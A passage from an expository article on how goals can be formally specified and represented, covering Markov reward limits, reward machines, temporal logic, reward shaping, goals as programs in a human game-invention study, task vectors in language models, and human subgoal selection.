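An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. This version of reward is more flexible than the one with a constant γ because the discount γ(t) can vary from step to step.

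The conveyor-belt goal breaks the fifth condition. After a squeak on the left, silence on the right is better than another squeak, but after silence on the left, a squeak on the right is better. The first step reverses the preference, which no γ(t) between 0 and 1 can do.

Ordinary human goals seem to break some of the other conditions. Someone may want to be 95% sure of catching a train and not care about being any surer, which violates independence. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that even a score for each complete run cannot express such a threshold, since a higher chance of a high-scoring run is always better. Someone who would refuse any amount of money to accept even a tiny risk to a child's life violates continuity. Bowling and colleagues reply to a related worry, that people choose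 irrationally, by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. The distinction is fair, but the traveller may act sensibly and still have a goal that no reward captures.

### Formats with a memory

A Markov reward can express the conveyor-belt goal if the state includes what the mouse did on the previous square. The reward is 1 for doing the opposite, which ranks both good policies above all others. So the limit depends on what counts as a state, and that may depend on the goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of someone walking to a park. Every route is equivalent if they only want to get there, but if they also want a coffee, they have to distinguish the routes that pass the café from the rest. On this account, the goal determines which differences an agent's description of the world has to include.

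A *reward machine* adds the memory explicitly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a device with a finite number of internal states. The machine moves between states when certain events happen, and supplies a reward function in each state. In one example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state, and picking up coffee moves it to a "has coffee" state. If the robot reaches the office in that state, it earns a reward of 1 and the run ends. Breaking a decoration ends the run with no reward. The same step into the office therefore earns 0 or 1 depending on whether the robot has already picked up coffee. The robot's position and the machine's state together determine the reward, so dynamic programming works again when applied to the pair.

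An agent that can see the machine's rules can also learn from its mistakes. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee earns no reward, but it can work out what the step would have earned with coffee, and so learn how to get there. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah that had to run back and forth between two points. Agents that learned from such imagined experience eventually completed about nine laps per run. Agents that treated each leg as a separate problem completed about six, because they ran to each point at full speed and overshot it.

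*Linear temporal logic* expresses similar goals as formulas, with operators for "next", "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until". The coffee task becomes

◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬broken

or "eventually get coffee and after that eventually reach the office, and never break anything". A formula is either true or false of a complete run, and a policy's score is the probability that it comes out true.

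Abel and Ho list both temporal logic and *average reward* as more expressive than Markov reward. Average reward scores a policy by its reward per step in the very long run. But Subramani and colleagues compared 17 formats, pair by pair, and found that temporal logic and average reward can each express some rankings that Markov reward cannot, and cannot express others that it can. For example, suppose a mouse has a tiny chance of stepping onto the cheese at each moment. It will get there eventually with probability 1, so the formula "eventually cheese" gives it a score of 1, however tiny the chance, and gives 0 to a mouse that never tries. Discounted reward cannot jump from 0 to 1 in this way, because a small change in a policy changes its value only slightly. But if three routes to the cheese differ in length, Markov reward can put all three in order, whereas a formula can only separate those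 that satisfy it from those that do not. Average reward is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning, so it cannot distinguish a mouse that starts eating after ten steps from one that starts after a thousand.

Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, because a reward machine with one state is a Markov reward. But reward machines cannot express some rankings that temporal logic can. Subramani and colleagues found no format that could express everything the others can and was also straightforward to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive formats are intractable in general.

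A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it also cannot count without limit. It can't check, in runs of any length, whether the mouse visited the left side exactly as often as the right, though a short computer program can. Davidson and colleagues, who studied games that people make up, write goals as *reward-producing programs*, executable code that reads a record of behaviour and returns a score. A program that awards points step by step works much like a reward function, but one that needs the whole run before it can return anything gives a planner no guidance along the way.

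### The same goal in different formats

Two reward functions can look very different and have the same content. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one can replace a reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are best. Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ the state after it. The extra terms over a run add up to

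[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), as long as the potential is zero wherever a run ends. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

This is *potential-based reward shaping*, and engineers use it to give an agent intermediate rewards on the way to a distant one. Abel and Ho show why the formula is needed with the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and stays motivated by trying to beat the previous day's time. If a coach awards a point for every minute gained but deducts none for minutes lost, the runner's best strategy is to slow down by five minutes, win them back, and repeat. After ten rounds the runner has 50 points and is no faster. If the potential is the number of minutes by which the runner beats five hours, the formula (with γ set to 1 for simplicity) deducts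 five points each time the runner slows down, so each round earns nothing overall.

Correctly shaped rewards can look stranger than incorrect ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues applied the formula to the coffee robot with γ at 0.9, using potentials of −0.9 before it has coffee, −1 afterwards, and 0 at the end of a run. Before it has coffee, the robot now earns 0.9 for breaking a decoration, but it also earns 0.09 for each step on which nothing happens. If it does nothing forever, its discounted total is 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which is also 0.9. A robot that delivers the coffee gets its old total plus 0.9. All three totals have risen by the same amount, so breaking a decoration is still no better than doing nothing.

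### Combining goals

The format of a goal matters when an agent has to combine it with another goal, as shown by the rat that averaged its routes to two small cheeses and missed both. On a five-by-five grid, the rat starts in the middle of the bottom row, with the big cheese in the middle of the top row and a small cheese halfway up each side. After four steps, one route reaches the blue cheese on the left and the other reaches the pink cheese on the right. The average of those two positions is the centre of the grid, two squares from either cheese. The best route for the combined goal takes twelve steps. It goes to blue, across to pink and then up to the big cheese, and neither of the original routes includes the leg from blue to pink.

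How the rat combines its goals depends on their format. If it adds up rewards for the cheeses, it trades them off against each other and may skip the pink cheese if the detour delays the big one too long. In temporal logic, it can join the goals with "and", as in ◇blue ∧ ◇pink ∧ ◇big. A run then satisfies the combined goal only if the rat eats all three.

Abel and Ho also describe work by Tasse and colleagues, who showed that under a few assumptions ordinary rewards can support "and", "or" and "not". For example, when every reward is 1 or 0, the smaller of two rewards works as "and", the larger as "or", and swapping 1 and 0 as "not". "Finish the marathon" and "do not get injured" then combine into a reward of 1 for finishing uninjured. The rat's goals do not combine this way if the state is only its position, because the rat can't be on the blue and the pink square at once. The state also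 needs to include some record of what the rat has already eaten.

### Searching for a goal in an unknown format

Researchers cannot tell what format an AI agent's goal takes from its behaviour alone. A coffee robot would act the same with the original reward or the shaped one, and a formula could produce the same deliveries. Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour face a related problem, since many rewards fit the same actions. Even a goal that Markov reward cannot express may not show in the agent's behaviour. A mouse with such a goal might always squeak on the left and stay quiet on the right, just as it would if it were rewarded for exactly those two acts. To tell the two goals apart, a researcher would need to know how the mouse ranks the policies it is not following.

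Looking inside the network for a goal helps only if the search allows for the format the goal takes. A probe that looks for one reward per position in the coffee robot's activity would find no consistent number for the office, which is worth 0 or 1 depending on what happened earlier. A search for a target state would miss "never break a decoration", because no single state fulfils it. A researcher who did find the shaped reward could misread its 0.9 for breakages as a goal of breaking decorations.

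The same assumption affects how people give goals to AI systems. Subramani and colleagues point out that many methods for learning a reward from human feedback train a model that takes one step as input and returns a number. Such a model is Markov by construction, so it cannot represent what people want when that depends on history the state does not record. Researchers have made early attempts to learn reward machines and temporal formulas instead.

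These results suggest a test for a trained agent. Suppose engineers train a network to control a robot that fetches coffee and delivers it to an office, but the network's input does not include whether the robot is carrying coffee. If the robot succeeds reliably, the network's activity should differ before and after pickup, even when the robot is in the same corridor with the same view. Researchers could use a probe to look for that difference, then patch it and see whether the robot turns towards the office or back to the coffee. A turn would show that the network keeps track of the stage, but not that it contains a reward machine, since the patch might only have changed the network's estimate of whether the robot has coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their agents the machine's state as an input, so their experiments cannot show whether a network would learn to track the state without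 that input.

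## Evidence that people build goals like programs

Researchers designed the coffee robot's goal to suit their formats, but people make up goals without thinking about formats. One man decided to park in every space in a supermarket's car park, and children stack blocks to see how high a tower gets before it falls. Davidson, Todd and colleagues collected 98 invented games and wrote each one as a program to find out whether programs can express goals like these (*Goals as reward-producing programs*, 2025).

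Participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks, furniture and toys. Each then invented a game for one player, with a scoring system, using only what was in the room. They described the game in English and could play it and then revise it. The team translated the descriptions by hand into a small programming language they adapted from a standard one for planning problems. Every program has a section of *preferences*, which describe what the player should do, and a scoring section. It can also have sections for setting up the room and ending the game.

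### One throwing game, line by line

An earlier version of the paper, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, includes the code for a throw from the rug into a bin. In a simplified notation, and with simple choices for the other sections, a complete game looks like this:

```
game bin_on_bed:
  setup:
    keep(some bin on bed)
  preference throw_in_bin, for some ball b and some bin h:
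    sequence:
      once:  player.on(rug) and player.holds(b)
      hold:  b.moving and not player.holds(b)
      once:  b.inside(h) and not b.moving
  end:    score >= 5
  score:  count(throw_in_bin)
```

The first line names the game. The setup section requires a bin on the bed, and `keep` means the bin has to stay there. The next section defines a successful throw of a ball (b) into a bin (h). `sequence` means the three conditions below it have to come true in order, with no gaps. The first `once` requires a moment when the player is on the rug holding the ball. The `hold` line requires that, from then on, the ball is moving and the player is not holding it. The last `once` requires a moment when the ball is at rest inside the bin. The score is the number of successful throws, and the game ends when it reaches five.

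A player who carries the ball to the bed and drops it in the bin scores nothing, because for a few moments the player is off the rug and still holding the ball. A throw that bounces off the wall and into the bin counts. The target state "ball in bin" alone could not distinguish these two cases. To score a game, the team's software converts the program into a reward machine and runs it over a recording of someone's play.

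### Shared parts and one-off ideas

The games reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody stacked balls. One participant specified that a beach ball should land on the bin because it was too big to fit inside.

Davidson and colleagues measured how much the games had in common by breaking the programs into small structures, such as "the player holds an object at some moment", ignoring which object it was. They found 126 different structures. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and the top three together describe a simple throw of a ball into a bin. Half of the structures, 63, appeared only once. Two of these came from a game that involved throwing a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

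Davidson and colleagues read the common structures as a sign that people build goals from reusable parts, and the rare ones as a sign of creativity. That is plausible, but ordinary English prose has much the same pattern, with a few words that appear constantly and many that appear once. Each participant also invented only one game, so the figures show that different people used the same parts but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that anyone reused a part in a second goal.

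Davidson and colleagues also checked their translations against what people did in the room. If a program captures a participant's goal, that participant's play should satisfy it. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own program, and 56 satisfied all of them. The other 42 may have been unlucky, or uninterested because nobody paid them to play well, or the translation may have missed what they meant.

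### A generator of new games

If people make goals by combining parts, a computer that combines the same parts sensibly should produce goals that seem human. The team's *Goal Program Generator* does this with a scoring function and a search. The scoring function gives each program g a fitness

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) is a list of 89 numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the program, and θ is a list of learned weights. Some of the 89 features measure the program's size. Others check whether it uses every object it introduces, or how many of its conditions some participant had met while playing.

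To learn the weights, the team made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by cutting out a random piece of the program and growing a random replacement. The result was usually grammatical but odd. Training then reduced the quantity

loss = −log [ e^f(real) / (e^f(real) + sum of e^f(corrupted)) ]

With one corrupted copy, the loss is 0.69 if both games score the same and 0.13 if the real game scores two points higher. Widening a gap that is already large barely reduces the loss, so training concentrates on corrupted games that still score close to the real ones or above them. This method is called *contrastive learning*.

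The search used an algorithm called *MAP-Elites*, which looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Its archive had 2,000 slots, each for a different kind of game, defined by features such as how many throwing or stacking preferences a game has. The search began with random programs and no human games. At each step it altered a program from the archive, sometimes by swapping pieces with another program, and kept the result if the slot for that kind of game was empty or held a less fit program. After about six million attempts, every slot was full, whereas the 98 human games would occupy only 47 of them.

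### Could people tell the difference?

Another 100 people rated games on seven five-point scales without knowing where the games came from. Thirty were real. Thirty were *matched*, meaning that the generator had made them for the same slots as the real ones, and thirty were *unmatched*, from slots with no human game. The language model GPT-4 helped turn all the programs, including the real ones, back into English. Four of the average ratings were:

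| Scale | Real | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Real and matched games showed no statistically significant differences on any of the seven scales. Raters found unmatched games harder to understand, less fun and less human-like. In one unmatched game, players aimed golf balls at a bin and lost four points for each ball that landed in it.

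The matched games were not just copies of the real ones. Only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of the recordings of play that satisfied some part of either game. A bigger worry is that the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 depending on the scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Davidson and colleagues therefore relied on statistical models that allow for differences between raters and between games. The ratings were good enough to distinguish the unmatched games, but this much noise can easily hide a small difference. In an analysis that also accounted for fitness, real games were rated more human-like than matched ones, but the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.056).

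The team then removed pieces of the generator to see which ones mattered. In 76% of the full generator's games, recorded play had satisfied every component. That share fell to 29% without the two features that measure whether a game is physically feasible, and to 61% without those that measure whether its parts belong together. Fitness dropped sharply without *crossover*, the swapping of pieces between programs. Six million programs drawn at random from the grammar filled only 251 slots. When the team learned the weights from 78 of the human games, the other 20 scored just as well.

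The feasibility result is less striking than it looks, because the removed features and the test relied on the same recordings. The importance of crossover shows that swapping pieces is a good way to search for programs, but people may search differently. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the scoring function may be overfitted (too closely tailored to their data). It gives its highest scores to simple throwing games, which were the most common kind.

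### Desires made of And, Or and Then

The study belongs to a tradition named after the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. It holds that people think by combining mental symbols according to rules, much as speakers combine words into sentences, which would explain how a finite mind can have an unlimited range of thoughts. Cognitive scientists had used small grammars of this kind to model how people learn concepts before *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) applied the approach to desires.

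The grammar joins simple goals with And, Or and Then. For example, someone may want either tea or both coffee and milk, and then a scone. Three plans satisfy this desire: tea and then a scone, coffee followed by milk and a scone, or milk followed by coffee and a scone. The model assumes that people tend to choose the plan whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks, and infers what someone probably wanted from what they did.

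Suppose a woman starts equally far from places A and C, and walks to A and then to C. She would choose this order half the time if she wanted to visit both in any order, and every time, barring mistakes, if she wanted A and then C. The probability that she chooses it two days in a row is a quarter under the first desire and 1 under the second. In line with these probabilities, participants favoured the ordered desire, and more strongly when they saw the same route on two days.

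Thirty-three people looked at 19 pictures of routes and rated how likely three desires were for each. Their ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's, compared with 0.80 for a simpler model that preferred short descriptions and only checked whether the route satisfied the desire. Both models used And, Or and Then, so the comparison supports the idea that people expect others to plan efficiently, but doesn't show whether they represent desires as programs. It also concerns the desires that people attribute to others, which may have a different format from their own.

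### Do people store the programs?

The 98 translations prove little about how people store goals, because a psychologist can predict people's choices with programs that are nowhere in their heads. The programming language was bound to fit the games, since Davidson and colleagues extended it whenever a game contained something it could not express. They also left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. They accept that translating by hand may be somewhat arbitrary, and suggest that language models could do it instead. That would make the translations less dependent on a few researchers, but participants would still have described their games in English, which has its own ways of saying "and", "until" and "then". A participant may have imagined a ball landing in a bin and divided the goal into parts only when typing it out.

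The games are also a special kind of goal, since participants were told to create something playful with a score. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can have a score, even if it is just one point for achieving the goal. They expect the approach to work for goals such as finding the light switch in a rented flat without bumping into anything, though the language would need new vocabulary. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2025), Davidson's doctoral thesis, extends the approach to a second environment and uses the programs to infer goals from behaviour.

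Abstract goals are harder to write as programs, and Davidson and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how to do so for "I want to do well in school." They suggest using a probability distribution over several programs, or a program with random elements. For example, one program might count good grades and another might count subjects the student understands. This could represent a student who is unsure what doing well means. But it doesn't explain how the student came up with those programs or why they all count as versions of one goal, which may be much of what makes the goal abstract.

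Better evidence would come from testing predictions that depend on how people store goals. If people store goals as programs, then of two goals with equally long English descriptions, the one with the longer program should be harder to remember. People who misremember a game should also tend to swap one whole part for another, such as the shelf for the bin. The 98-game study did not test memory, and its generator does not account for any limits on how complicated a goal people can handle. *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis* (Byers, Zhao and Niv) suggests that programs might be useful to a mind because there are too many possible states to consider each one as a goal, and programs could narrow the choice. So far this is a proposal about how to model people.

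### Programs as guesses about an agent's goal

Programs can help researchers search for an AI agent's goal even if people do not store goals as programs. A researcher needs a list of goals the agent might have, and a list of places or objects would leave out goals such as "throw the ball from the rug". A grammar can generate an unlimited list of goal programs, starting with the shortest. The researcher can use each program to score recordings of the agent and keep the programs that give it high scores.

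Suppose engineers have trained a simulated robot to throw balls from the rug into a bin on the bed. Its behaviour fits the program above, but also "get a ball into the bin by any means" and "get a ball onto the bed". Researchers can pick situations in which these programs disagree. Moving the bin to the floor shows whether the robot aims for the bin or the bed. Starting the robot beside the bin with a ball in its hand shows whether it goes back to the rug to throw. A program that still predicts the robot's behaviour in such tests describes its goal well, but, as with people, the robot may not store the goal in that form.

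### How language models represent a task

Researchers can look inside a model for the format in which it represents goals. They have made the most progress with simple tasks in language models, such as naming a country's capital. These tasks are much simpler than games, but Davidson's thesis treats this work as a step towards asking how language models represent goals.

A user can set such a task by instruction ("name the capital") or by example ("Japan: Tokyo; Chile: Santiago; Egypt:"). If a model stores tasks in a common format, both should produce the same internal state. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), using a method developed by Todd and colleagues. The method concerns *attention heads*, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another.

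The researchers first record each head's average output on prompts with good examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model can no longer tell what the task is, and restore one head's average output at a time:

effect of a head = P(right answer with the head restored) − P(right answer without)

A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects. Adding this vector to the model's activity on the bare prompt "Egypt:" can make the model answer "Cairo".

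Davidson and colleagues successfully extended the method to instructions. In the best models, vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare prompts from below 20% to above 50%. But instructions and examples mostly relied on different heads. The top 20 heads for each had only 4 in common in models with 8 billion parameters, and 7 in models with 3 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well as adding both. The team concludes that it would be hard to monitor which task a model is doing across every way of setting it. They also note that a common representation may exist even though their method did not find one.

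Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used another method to look for a task representation that instructions and examples share. They translated each attention head's output into words and selected the heads whose words described the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" on antonym prompts. In one of the 8-billion-parameter models that Davidson's team had used, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average. Yang and colleagues then copied the heads' average activity into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not help in the same way. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. They were also less active when the model answered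 wrongly, and boosting them corrected some errors.

The two results are compatible, because one team selected heads by their effect on the answer and the other by their meaning. Yang's criterion was also lenient, since a head qualified if a task word was among its top ten words on at least a tenth of the prompts. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. Function vectors for the same concept were almost unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Vectors from heads chosen for their consistency across formats were more stable and steered the model better in unfamiliar formats, but function vectors steered it better when the format stayed the same. Monitoring a model may therefore require different heads from controlling it as strongly as possible. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes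 of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) attributes some of the contradictions in this field to competing definitions of a task vector.

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that task representations which can be moved to another prompt tend to appear only at key points, such as the colon just before an answer, so researchers who look at other points could miss them. People may also retrieve their goals only when they need them.

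These experiments move a whole task at once, so they do not show whether it has parts, as a program does. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) makes the related point that reading a task from a model's activity does not reveal which components of the intended concept the model has picked up. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) did split task vectors into two parts, one for recognising the task and one for learning how inputs map to answers. Adjusting these parts steered models better than the original vectors did. But adjusting random directions sometimes helped too, and the two parts are not pieces of a goal, as the rug and the bin are.

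Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied how language models answer two-step questions, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. On some questions, the models worked out the intermediate answer on the way to the final one. On others, they reached the final answer with no detectable trace of the intermediate one. So a model can solve a problem that is naturally described as a two-step program without running those two steps.

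If an agent stores its goals like programs, researchers should be able to change one part and leave the rest alone. They could train the throwing robot on several goals, some with a bin as the target and some with a shelf, then patch only the activity that encodes the target, changing it from the bin to the shelf. The robot should then throw at the shelf but still go to the rug first, even if it never trained on that combination. Nobody appears to have tried this on an agent whose goal has parts that unfold over time.

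## How people break goals into subgoals

Most everyday goals involve a series of steps. Making a cup of coffee means adding the coffee, the sugar and the cream, and each of these takes several smaller actions. Psychologists once explained such sequences as chains in which each action triggers the next. But in 1951 Karl Lashley pointed out that different actions can follow the same action on different occasions, so the action someone has just finished does not determine what they should do next.

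Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, divided making instant coffee into 37 steps, three of which are stirs. The person adds sugar after the first stir, adds cream after the second, and puts down the spoon and drinks after the third. After each of the first two stirs, the person is holding a spoon and looking at a cup of brown liquid, so neither the last action nor the surroundings determine whether sugar or cream comes next. Lashley concluded from this kind of ambiguity that people must also represent the sequence as a whole, in what psychologists call a *schema*.

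### The test-operate-test-exit loop

George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed a mechanism in their 1960 book *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*. People, they suggested, act in loops. For the sugar, the loop goes like this:

1. Test: is the coffee sweet enough?
2. Operate: if not, add a spoonful of sugar and stir.
3. Test again, and repeat step 2 if the coffee is still not sweet enough.
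4. Exit: once it is, move on.

Loops can contain other loops. Adding a spoonful involves picking up the spoon, which has its own test (is the spoon in my hand?). The sugar loop belongs to a larger loop, which tests whether the drink is ready and, if not, runs the loops for coffee, sugar and cream. This deals with Lashley's problem, because what follows a stir depends on which loop the stir belongs to. The larger loop stays open while the smaller ones run, much as *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes* (Badre and Desrochers, 2019) describes a main goal that runs in the background while people set and carry out subgoals.

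In such a loop, the test compares the world with the goal. Looking isn't always enough for this test. Sweetened coffee looks the same as unsweetened coffee, so the person making it has to taste it or remember adding the sugar. The loop also doesn't explain why people divide the task into these parts and not others. *Everyday robotic action* warns that an observer can describe actions as a hierarchy without showing that the mind uses one to control them.

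### Options and pseudo-rewards

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* defines subgoals more exactly. The agent can choose either a single action or an *option*, which consists of a start condition, a policy and a stopping condition. An option for adding sugar could start whenever there is coffee in the cup and sugar within reach. Its policy specifies what to do in each situation, and the agent follows it until the sugar is in the cup, then chooses again.

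Learning such an option takes feedback, but adding sugar brings no reward until the first sip. The agent therefore gives itself a *pseudo-reward* for reaching the subgoal. The pseudo-reward trains only the option's own policy, while the real reward trains the choice between options. An option's policy can thus be quite habitual and still serve a goal. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* finds a similar idea in William James, who thought that people deliberate only occasionally, mostly to choose and launch habits.

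Behaviour alone cannot show whether someone uses options. Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a Markov problem every hierarchical policy has a non-hierarchical equivalent. So they looked for a sign of subgoals in the brain.

### Moving the subgoal

Reinforcement learning agents learn from *prediction errors*, the difference between what they expected and what they got:

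error = reward + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

Many studies have found brain responses that track such errors. An agent with options should compute one error for the goal and another, based on the pseudo-reward, for the current subgoal. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues devised a game in which the subgoal error could occur alone. Players steered a truck to a package and then delivered it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck reached it. The possible places lay on an ellipse with the truck at one focus and the house at the other, so the whole journey stayed the same length even when the package moved nearer to the truck or farther from it.

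Suppose the truck is 9 steps from the package and 18 from the house, by way of the package. Let γ be 0.9, and let the value of a position be 0.9 to the power of the distance left. The truck takes one step, and the package either stays or jumps:

| What the package does | Steps left to the package | Steps left in total | Goal error | Subgoal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, or jumps to a place equally far away | 8 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
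| Jumps farther away | 14 | 17 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Jumps closer | 2 | 17 | 0 | +0.34 |

An agent without subgoals should not care about any of these jumps.

Nine people played while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The voltage at the top of the head was lower after the package jumped farther away than after a jump that left its distance unchanged. A similar dip typically follows bad news about a reward. Another 30 people played in a scanner. The more a jump increased the distance to the package, the more activity they showed in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline. In a smaller group of 14, jumps that brought the package closer activated the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds when a reward is better than expected.

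Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues also tested whether players simply enjoyed picking up packages. If they did, the package would carry a real reward, and even an agent without subgoals would react to the jumps. When 22 people chose between two packages, they strongly preferred the shorter total journey, and the distance to the package made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that people treated the package only as a means.

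A follow-up study, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, 2019), found that activity in the same midline area also rose when the package jumped closer. The area therefore seems to respond to surprise about the subgoal, whether good or bad. An agent could not learn from that signal alone, since it would not know whether to repeat or avoid what it had done. The team then made jumps that changed the distances to the subgoal and the goal at once. They expected the area to track both distances, but it tracked only the distance to the goal, although an earlier study by Diuk and colleagues had found activity related to both levels. The brain seems to register progress towards subgoals, at least when nothing more important has changed, but it is less clear that it does so to train options.

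### What makes a good subgoal

Badly chosen subgoals can make learning slower than having no subgoals at all. *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk et al., 2014) simulated agents finding their way through four connected rooms. Compared with an agent that had no options (policies for reaching subgoals), an agent with options for reaching the doorways learned the route much faster, and one with options for reaching the corners learned it much more slowly.

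Solway and colleagues proposed a way to score any set of options. Imagine an agent that has the options but fills in all its choices at random. The score is the probability that it happens to take the best route on every trip it might face:

P(best routes | options) = Σ P(best routes | policies) × P(policies | options)

where the sum runs over all the ways of filling in the policies. Options have a cost, because they add alternatives. At a crossroads with three exits, a random choice is right one time in three, but with an extra option available it is right only one time in four. On the other hand, the agent has to get an option's steps right only once, and can then use them on many trips. The set with the highest score also minimises the average number of attempts (a geometric mean) that the agent needs to find a solution. In environments such as the four rooms, it divides the map at *bottlenecks*,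 narrow links between well-connected regions.

To see whether people find bottlenecks, Solway and colleagues taught 40 participants which places in an imaginary town were next to each other, without showing them a map. Every place had three neighbours, but a single road joined the two halves of the town. Participants then chose where to put a bus stop they could travel to from anywhere. They picked the two places at the ends of that road 4.4 times as often as the others, after adjustment for chance.

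A bus stop in the middle is useful whether or not someone thinks in subgoals, so this experiment mainly shows that people had worked out the town's layout. Later experiments left out the bus stop. In one, ten people had to name any place on the best route, and they mostly named the bottleneck. In another, 21 people judged whether a place lay on the best route, and they answered faster when it was a bottleneck. Solway and colleagues infer that people think of the crossing between regions first and fill in the details afterwards.

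### Trading the quality of a plan against the cost of planning

In Solway's account, good subgoals are ones that an agent can reuse. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, argue that subgoals can help even without reuse, because they reduce the computation needed for planning. Someone who rarely walks from work to the post office might go by way of a familiar café. The route may be a little longer, but it takes less thought to plan.

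The model starts with the worth of planning and making a trip from a place s to a subgoal z:

R(s, z) = average of [−(length of the plan) − (time spent searching for it)]

The planner then picks the best series of subgoals from a set Z on the way to the goal g:

V_Z(s, g) = max over z of [R(s, z) + V_Z(z, g)], with V_Z(g, g) = 0

It can also choose z = g and go straight to the goal. Finally, the value of the whole set is its average over the trips the person might have to make, weighted by how likely each one is:

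V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) × V_Z(s, g)

The best subgoals are the ones that maximise V(Z). A map of seven places illustrates the calculation for a single trip:

```
A             F
|\           /|
| C -- D -- E |
|/           \|
B             G
```

Suppose someone wants to go from A to G using a method called *iterative deepening*. They check the starting place, then all routes of one step, then start again with routes of up to two steps, and so on until they find the goal. They never revisit a place on the same route, and they try neighbours in alphabetical order. Counting every place they check, including repeats, gives these costs:

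| Subgoal | Places checked | Steps walked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 4 | 33 |
| C | 4 + 21 = 25 | 4 | 29 |
| D | 10 + 11 = 21 | 4 | 25 |
| E | 18 + 5 = 23 | 4 | 27 |

Stopping at D to plan again saves the most computation, because two short searches take less than one long one. But this depends on the search method. Correa and colleagues show that a subgoal makes things worse for someone who wanders at random until they reach the goal, since they might have reached it without passing through the subgoal.

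D also has the highest *betweenness centrality*, a measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. Of the map's 21 pairs of places, D lies between nine, C and E between eight each, and the other four places between none. Someone who chose the place with the most neighbours would instead pick C or E, which have three each, while D has two.

Bottlenecks as obvious as D are of little use for comparing theories, because nearly all of them predict the same choice. Correa and colleagues therefore compared the theories' predictions on all 11,117 connected maps with eight places, and tested 806 people on 30 of them. The participants made 30 longer trips, seeing only the roads from their current place, with short trips in between to even out how often they visited each place. Between trips they could look at the full set of roads. Afterwards they said which place they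 would use as a subgoal on various trips. The table shows how much better each account predicted these answers than random choice did (a likelihood-ratio statistic, where higher is better):

| Account of how people choose | Improvement over random choice |
|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues' optimal hierarchy | 3,930 |
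| Clusters of closely linked places | 3,679 |
| How often the person had visited the place | 3,223 |
| Number of neighbours | 2,534 |
| Planning cost, random wandering | 687 |

Breadth-first search checks all places one step away, then all places two steps away, and so on. It remembers the places it has checked, so it needs more memory than iterative deepening but less time. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov et al., 2020) proposes that people group places into clusters by inferring which ones belong together.

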